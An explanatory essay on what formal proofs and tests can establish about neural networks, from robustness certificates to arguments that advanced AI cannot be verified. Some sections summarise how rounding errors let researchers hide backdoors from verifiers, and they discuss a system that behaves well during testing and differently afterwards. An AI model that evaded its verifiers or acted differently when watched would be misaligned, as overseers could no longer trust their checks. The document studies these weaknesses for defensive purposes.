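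Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph "dog", and a tool proves that the model gives the same label to every picture within 2/255 of that photograph in every colour value. The model is then right about all of these pictures if they all show a dog. This assumption about f is usually safe for such small changes, but no tool checks it, and it can fail in medicine. Suppose adding a faint tumour to a healthy scan changes no pixel by more than 1%. If a tool proves that the model answers "healthy" for every scan within 1% of the healthy one, it has proved that the model will miss the tumour.

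The certified regions also cover almost none of the domain. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. A region that extends 2/255 in both directions covers at most 4/255 of each number's range, so it fills no more than (4/255)³⁰⁷² of the domain, or about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³. 10,000 such regions would fill less than 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the domain.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because nearly all of the domain is noise that no camera will ever record. But a new photograph of a dog will almost certainly lie outside every certified region too, since two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart can easily differ by more than 2/255 in some pixel. Running the verifier on each new photograph would show whether the model's label is stable around it, but not whether the label is right.

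Robustness proofs are useful against an attacker who makes small changes to an already labelled image. They provide little information about the pointwise error on a new image, which is what a doctor or a driver cares about.

The tools can certify more when the correct output is formally defined. A *learned index* is a network that predicts where a record is stored in a sorted database. The database determines the correct position, so developers can specify the range in which the network's answer must lie for each interval of keys. A proof that the answer stays in that range bounds the true error for every key in the interval. The competition's database instances contain such claims.

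The safety certificates for control systems are broader in one respect, because their claims cover every state within the allowed limits. The tool proved six of the twelve claims and refuted the other six. However, the networks have only two to six inputs, and the claims concern safety conditions rather than the distance to a target.

Power grids are an intermediate case. Some neural networks predict how much each generator should produce. Developers may not know the cheapest solution for every level of demand, but they can write down the physical limits that any solution must satisfy. Verifiers check how badly the network's predictions can violate these limits. A prediction that satisfies all of them can still be far from the cheapest solution.

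### Bounding the error with a differential equation

We can bound the error of one kind of model, the *physics-informed neural network*, at every input without knowing any right answers. The target f is the solution of a *differential equation*, which describes how a quantity changes. Developers train the network f̂ to satisfy this equation as closely as possible. They can then put f̂ into the equation and calculate the *residual*, the amount by which the equation fails to hold, using only the weights and the equation.

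The arch illustrates how this works. It is the only function whose second derivative is −2 everywhere and whose value is 0 at both ends, x = 0 and x = 1. Suppose we know these conditions but not the formula x(1 − x). Let f̂ be a smooth model that is exactly 0 at both ends. Its residual is

r(x) = f̂″(x) + 2.

If the residual lies between −R and R on the whole domain, the pointwise error satisfies

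|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ R·x(1 − x)/2 ≤ R/8.

To see why, let e be the difference f̂ − f, whose second derivative is r. Subtracting the parabola R·x(1 − x)/2 from e gives a function with second derivative r + R, because the parabola's second derivative is −R. Since r + R is never negative, the function's graph never bends downwards. The function is 0 at both ends, so it can't be positive in between, which means e is never larger than the parabola. The same argument applies to −e.

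Suppose the model is the arch plus a small ripple, 0.001·sin(5πx). The ripple's second derivative reaches 0.247, so R = 0.247 and the error is at most 0.031 everywhere. The true worst-case error is 0.001, about 31 times smaller. The bound is correct but loose because even a very small ripple can have a large second derivative.

Bounds of this kind depend on several conditions:

- *A small residual must imply a small error.* This is a property of the equation, and some equations are much less forgiving than this one. For an equation of the form y′ = g(y), where g has slopes of up to 1, a residual of R can grow into an error of about 22,000·R by time 10.
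- *The bound on the residual must hold at every input.* Calculating the residual at a thousand points leaves the same gaps as any other finite set of tests.
- *The model must be smooth enough.* The tent's second derivative is 0 except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Ignoring the kink gives R = 2 and an error bound of 0.25, which happens to be right. But a tent of height 10 gives the same R, and its error is 9.75. Developers therefore use smooth activations such as tanh for equations like this one.
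- *The equation must describe the real system.* The bound measures the distance to the equation's solution, and it can't detect that somebody left out friction.

*Certified machine learning* (Birgit Hillebrecht and Benjamin Unger, 2022) derives a bound on the error of a learned model's solution to equations that describe change over time. The bound holds for inputs outside the training data and can be computed without knowing the true solution. The paper applies it to two small example problems.

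Eiras and colleagues (2024) addressed the second condition in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* by extending linear relaxation to a network's derivatives. This let them bound the residual over the whole domain for networks that solve four well-known equations, including Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Bounding the error itself also requires knowing how strongly the equation magnifies a residual.

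### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, because the format cannot store the final 1 in 10,000,000,000,000,001. If the computer subtracts first, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. So the same network can give different outputs on two machines that add the same numbers in a different order.

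In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) used floating-point error to attack ordinary trained networks that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain pictures. They found pictures inside the certified regions that the running network labelled differently. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

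In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues deliberately added a few neurons with very large weights to a network so that rounding hid a backdoor from the verifier. A small pattern in the picture triggers the backdoor.

A verification tool can round all its lower bounds down and all its upper bounds up, which makes its proof correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this doesn't guarantee the proof is correct for the network that actually runs. They built networks that detect features of the computer running them, such as the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

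Attackers built most of these networks, and a network trained by an honest developer is unlikely to contain a constant like 10¹⁶. For such a network, rounding matters mainly when an output is very close to a threshold. Proving the claim with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error guards against this.

The competition organisers ran into the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a claim only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could correctly prove a claim that another was credited with refuting. In 2026, a counterexample counted as a refutation only if the network's output, as computed by a fixed reference program, broke the claim with no tolerance. A tool whose counterexample missed by no more than 0.0001 still got its points, but the result couldn't be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the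 reference program rounds too, so the most borderline cases have no verdict that holds on every machine.

Ordinary programming errors may be a bigger concern. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-place tool 94 times. One set of instances tests for such errors directly by hiding counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find.

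A tool's verdict is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that somebody can check. Some researchers are working on verifiers that write out their proofs, so that a much simpler program could check every step. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

### Proofs that use how a model works

The methods above treat all networks of a given type alike. Another approach is to work out how a particular trained model computes its answers and base a proof on that.

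Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main example was a small transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The correct output is known for every input, and there are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, so running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy. This computation is a proof, but a long one, and with twenty numbers instead of four it would be too long to run.

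A shorter proof uses the model's internal structure. The transformer attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to into its output. The proof can therefore group inputs by a few features, such as the largest number and the largest of the others, and check only the worst case in each group. With three such features, there are at most 64³ = 262,144 groups. If this explanation of the model is wrong, the proof is still valid but guarantees only a low accuracy.

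Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy, but a more faithful understanding of the model improved the guarantee. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Each small deviation from the ideal mechanism does little harm in practice, but the guarantee from a short proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the deviations do as much harm as possible at once.

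These proofs cover the whole domain and compare the model with the true target, which robustness proofs don't. But they only bound the share of inputs on which the model is right. Unless that share is 100%, we can't use them to determine whether the model is right about a given input.

Later work has continued to use small models. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Each input is a pair of rearrangements, and there are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained.

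If no proof is available, one can still try to estimate how often a model does something rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) studies this in transformers with one, two or four layers, using tokens that the model outputs with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

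*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two alternatives to plain sampling. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often, and corrects for the resulting bias. *Activation extrapolation* records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and uses it to estimate how often the rare output would occur. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find suitable inputs, which may be very hard if the output occurs only in a small region of the input space or is triggered by a deliberate backdoor. Activation extrapolation avoids this search but needs the fitted distribution to be accurate far into its tail, where there are no data.

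Neither method gives a guarantee. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applied a related idea to larger language models. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query would be to do so in a set up to a thousand times larger. The forecast assumes the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

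## Do these proofs show that advanced AI systems cannot be verified?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and leading language models are far larger. Some researchers argue that better tools will never close this gap, because the limits from computability and complexity theory apply to any sufficiently capable AI system. Their argument usually goes like this:

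1. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves safely on every input.
2. An advanced AI system is general enough for this theorem to apply.
3. So nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe.
4. Society must therefore limit what these systems can do, or accept a risk that nobody can rule out.

Step 1 follows from Rice's theorem. Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because a method that fails on some programs may still work on the one we care about. For example, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but x² + y² + 1 = 0 clearly has none.

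Four papers make versions of this argument. One is a survey that appeared in a journal, and the other three are preprints.

### A survey of impossibility results

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list more than 40 results that limit what AI systems, or the people controlling them, can do, and record which ones have a rigorous proof. Rice's theorem does, but the "uncontrollability of AI" has been proved only under what they call degenerate conditions. They point out that this proof would apply equally to controlling other people, or even oneself.

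Two of the results concern verification. "Unverifiability" is a limit on checking proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. "Uncontainability" means nobody can reliably recognise in advance that a superintelligent system intends to harm people. Brcic and Yampolskiy derive both from Rice's theorem and conclude that nobody can prove an AI system completely safe, although probabilistic guarantees are possible.

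Rice's theorem doesn't support the word "ever", since it allows proofs about particular systems. But Brcic and Yampolskiy also give a better reason, which is that AI systems act in a physical world whose basic laws we don't fully know. A proof about a robot is about a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, and no proof can establish that the description is accurate. The same is true of proofs about bridges and lifts, so this problem isn't specific to AI.

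### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and claims that no AI system can meet the standards of safety-critical engineering. It starts from the observation that developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules a system should follow. Yao argues that making the system safe requires examples that cover all those rules, and that producing these examples requires the list developers couldn't write. But radiologists can label scans correctly without being able to write down how they do it. The real difficulty is that the examples don't cover every input, so errors on the inputs between them can go unnoticed.

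Yao adds five mathematical arguments and considers each one sufficient on its own. Two of them can be checked fairly easily.

One result is that deciding whether a system is safe on every input is co-NP-complete. The proof resembles the one with the 3-SAT network. The system acts safely on inputs that make a logical formula with m true-or-false variables true, and unsafely on inputs that make it false, so it is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. The proof assumes that the system can represent any such formula.

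Yao extends this result to systems that may fail occasionally, but only for failure rates below 1/2ᵐ, the rate caused by a single bad input. Yao argues that high-stakes systems must fail less than once in a billion decisions, since at that rate a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second would fail every 11.6 days. Yao also claims that checking whether a system meets this target is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But 1/2³⁰ is slightly less than one in a billion, so the proof doesn't cover the target when m is 30 or more. If m is 29 or less, there are at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

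For larger m, deciding exactly whether the failure rate is above one in a billion can still be hard. But if testers can recognise an unsafe action, three billion random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion.

The other argument is that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen weights have no chance of producing one. Yao concludes that training will almost never find one either. A network counts as safe if its safety margin, roughly the distance from its inputs to the nearest point where it would act unsafely, is at least ε. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε, but also states that the margin changes continuously with the weights, which contradicts this. If a network has a margin of 2ε, all networks with nearly the same weights have a margin above ε, so the safe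 networks fill a positive volume in the space of weights.

In an experiment by Yao, 186 of 50,000 random linear systems (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This requirement is weaker than having a safety margin, but the result shows that acceptable systems can be rare without being impossible to find. Training can find rare systems, and it routinely produces networks that read handwriting even though almost no randomly chosen network can.

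### Complex cases and fixed verifiers

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers single decisions instead of whole models. For example, a car's computer chooses a speed based on a camera picture, and a verifier has to prove that this choice complies with a safety policy.

The argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. The proof goes as follows:

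1. Write each case (the input, the output and the policy) as a string x of zeros and ones.
2. Assume that at infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed share of all strings comply with the policy. Most strings are complex, so there are compliant strings of arbitrarily high complexity.
3. Choose a verifier, meaning a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. Suppose it proves "x complies, and its complexity is above 1,000,000 bits".
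4. Write a program that goes through the verifier's proofs until it finds one of this form, and then prints x. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits of code, plus 20 bits to write the number 1,000,000.
5. A program of 10,020 bits now prints x, so the complexity of x is at most 10,020 bits. The verifier has proved something false, which contradicts step 3.

Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every fixed verifier has a limit such that it can't prove any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above such a limit.

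This conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof only rules out certifying that a case is both compliant *and* complex. A safety verifier only has to prove that the case is compliant. Suppose each case consists of a camera picture followed by one byte for the speed, from 0 to 255 km/h, and the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h. About a fifth of all strings comply, so the assumption in step 2 holds. However complex the picture is, the verifier can certify every compliant case by reading only the last byte.

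For some other policies, every fixed verifier misses some compliant cases. For example, if the AI system writes control programs and the policy is that they must never halt, no verifier can certify every compliant program. This limit comes from the halting problem rather than from complexity.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is useful because checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one. But it wouldn't avoid the claimed limit, because the AI system has nothing to attach if the formal system contains no proof that a case complies.

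### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite their own code. According to the paper's main theorem, no verifier for all such systems can be sound, complete and fast at the same time.

For systems with unlimited inputs, this impossibility result follows from Rice's theorem. Real machines have finite memory, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can decide whether one fixed finite machine is safe, though it may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita then requires a guarantee that covers finite machines of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, so no algorithm can provide this guarantee for every safety property.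 But developers usually need a guarantee only for the hardware they use.

Verification can also be useful without being complete. An aviation authority needs a method that never approves an unsafe aircraft and approves enough safe ones, but the method doesn't have to approve every possible safe design. A sound verifier that often answers "unknown" would work the same way, though it would keep some safe systems out of use.

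Self-modification makes verification harder, because a certificate for one version of a system doesn't automatically cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, under some further conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

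The paper draws two conclusions from this theorem. One is that no algorithm can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know the current program is safe. The paper's own example contradicts this. In the example, a program is "safe" if it gives an output for every input, and the rule that produces its successor removes all outputs except the one for input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, which is easy to predict, but no algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe. The conclusion holds for some other rules, such as one under which a program replaces itself with any program it has written.

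The other conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a permanent certificate, need not hold if the system can't modify some part of itself. Suppose a car keeps rewriting its driving program, but a short program that it can't alter caps the speed at 50 km/h and stops the car if no instruction arrives in time. The car will always obey the speed limit, even if its driving keeps changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting self-modification in this way avoids the theorem, but sees it as a sacrifice of generality.

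The paper also proves that a system can fool any verifier that observes its behaviour on only finitely many inputs at a time, as in the hidden bump example. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time has this weakness. That is true of testing but not of proofs. For example, the algebra for the tent covered infinitely many inputs because it used the network's weights.

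### Designing a system so that a proof exists

Developers can design the system so that a proof is easy to find, rather than take whatever training produces and then look for one.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such proposal, by Melo and colleagues (2025), which would restrict advanced AI to finite machines that are guaranteed to halt. Halting alone isn't enough, because the models built from a program P in an earlier section always halted, yet no algorithm could decide which of them were right on every input. It helps more if each part of a system comes with its own proof. If one part provably outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the next part provably works for every such number, a one-line proof shows that the two work together.

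In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

In a simple version for a car, a large network could suggest a speed, and a short program could cap it so that the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. A car that brakes at *a* m/s² needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop from a speed of *v* m/s. With *a* = 5 and an obstacle 40 metres ahead, the cap is √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If we ignore reaction time and assume that the obstacle stands still, the proof that the car can stop in time takes a few lines. It holds whatever speed the network suggests, so nobody has to understand the network.

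The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world. On a wet road the brakes may slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second squared, and it would need 80 metres to stop. The program also needs the correct distance to the obstacle, which here is 40 metres. If another network estimates that distance from camera images, the proof does not show that the estimate is correct.

Requiring proofs also prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complicated, as Gumbau Mezquita points out. Gumbau Mezquita argues that anything able to supervise a general AI system must be equally general, and so equally hard to verify. Proof checking is an exception, because a program of a few hundred lines can check every step of a proof that took great ingenuity to find.

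### A proof needs a definition of harm

Yao's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on any of the theorems, is that engineers normally verify a system against a complete description of what it should do, and nobody has such a description for "don't manipulate people". Yao compares this to asking an auditor to certify that a company obeys "the law" without saying which country's law.

An incomplete specification can still be useful. The stopping rule for the car covers only one kind of accident, but does so under every condition the model includes. A complete specification is hardest to write for systems such as chatbots, where much of the possible harm depends on what a sentence means to the reader. Developers could prove that a chatbot never outputs a word from a fixed list, but it could still give dangerous advice in other words.

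They could also train a second network to recognise harmful answers and use it as the specification. A proof would then show that the chatbot never gives an answer that the second network labels harmful. But the second network is also a learned model, and its error at untested inputs is unknown, so the proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network fails to recognise.

What is missing here is information, so faster verification tools wouldn't help, but a better description of harm would.

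### Legal demands

Lawmakers have begun to require that AI systems be trustworthy, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, discuss three principles behind such rules:

- *Algorithmic transparency* means that lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people can see which factors determine a decision.
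- *Algorithmic accountability* concerns who is responsible when a decision causes harm.
- The *right to explanation* entitles people affected by a decision to know all the factors that led to it.

They regard transparency as the basis of the other two. In their mathematical definition, an implementation is transparent if its result depends only on the input, not on how the computer represents it. They prove that a function has a transparent implementation on a digital computer exactly when it is computable, and they treat this as a minimum requirement for the legal principle.

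This definition differs from what people usually want from an explanation. Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who earns at least €30,000 a year. As a function of real numbers, this rule jumps at 30,000, so it isn't computable and has no transparent implementation. But the rule is easy to explain, and the bank's computer can apply it exactly, because it records incomes in whole cents. A network with a billion weights, by contrast, can compute its scores transparently under this definition even if nobody can explain them.

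Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, conclude that transparency and the right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware in some settings. They add that this depends heavily on the mathematical description of correct behaviour. The loan rule is a good example of this. They also call their standard of trustworthiness, verifiably correct results, rather strict and say that other standards are easier to meet in practice.

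Boche, Fono and Kutyniok suggest that analog computers might offer guarantees that digital ones can't. Their model of such a computer, the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, can't compute square roots or logarithms, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could build one. They also think people may adopt AI systems without strict guarantees if the systems do better than humans on average. For example, people might accept self-driving cars that have better accident statistics than human drivers, although questions of liability could still limit their adoption.

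Whether a law conflicts with these limits therefore depends on what it requires. If it required proof of a correct answer at every input, the developers of an X-ray model could not comply, because nobody has a formula for the correct answers. If the law instead set a maximum failure rate for a particular use, they could show compliance by testing.

### What can a test report claim?

A model that passes 3,000 trials may still fail on other inputs. If the trials used randomly chosen scans, the 3/n rule allows a failure rate of up to 0.1%. At that rate, the model would make about 1,000 mistakes a year if it read a million scans.

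Tests can miss a failure even when they cover much of the domain. Suppose an archive contains 6,000 scans and the model is wrong about exactly one of them. Testing it on a random half of the archive will miss the mistake half the time.

Confirming a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of tests. The three billion tests for Yao's target would take about 35 days at 1,000 tests per second. But if a person needed one minute to judge each answer, judging them all would take about 5,700 years.

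A report also applies only to the version tested. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that changes after every round of testing. In round t, the tests are the inputs 0 to t, and the system is right on all of these and wrong on every larger input. It passes every round because the tests follow a known list. Fresh tests drawn at random from a much wider range would almost certainly expose it. Even with fresh tests, each new version needs its own certificate, and if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, we should expect about one wrong certificate per thousand versions.

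Yao raises the more serious problem that a capable system might behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Test results would then be weak evidence of how the system behaves in real use, however many tests there were. Auditors can reduce this problem by judging a random sample of cases from real use, but they would discover harm only after it had happened.

Developers of safety-critical systems often present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The wording of each claim has to match its evidence.

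| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random tests, no failures | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of inputs from this source cause a failure | The model never fails |
| A month of expert attacks, no failures | These experts found no failure in a month | Failures are rarer than some stated rate |
| Proof that the label is stable around a picture | No small change to this picture changes the label | The label is right |
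| Proof that the car can stop in time | The car stops if the distance and braking figures are right | The car never hits anything |

A safety case can also combine proofs with tests. For the car, the proof covers the braking, and tests can measure how often the camera network overestimates the distance to an obstacle. Three million random tests without such a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that at most one reading in a million is too high. But a car that takes ten readings per second could still get one dangerous reading about every 28 hours of driving. The developers would need more tests, a second sensor, or a larger safety margin in the braking rule.
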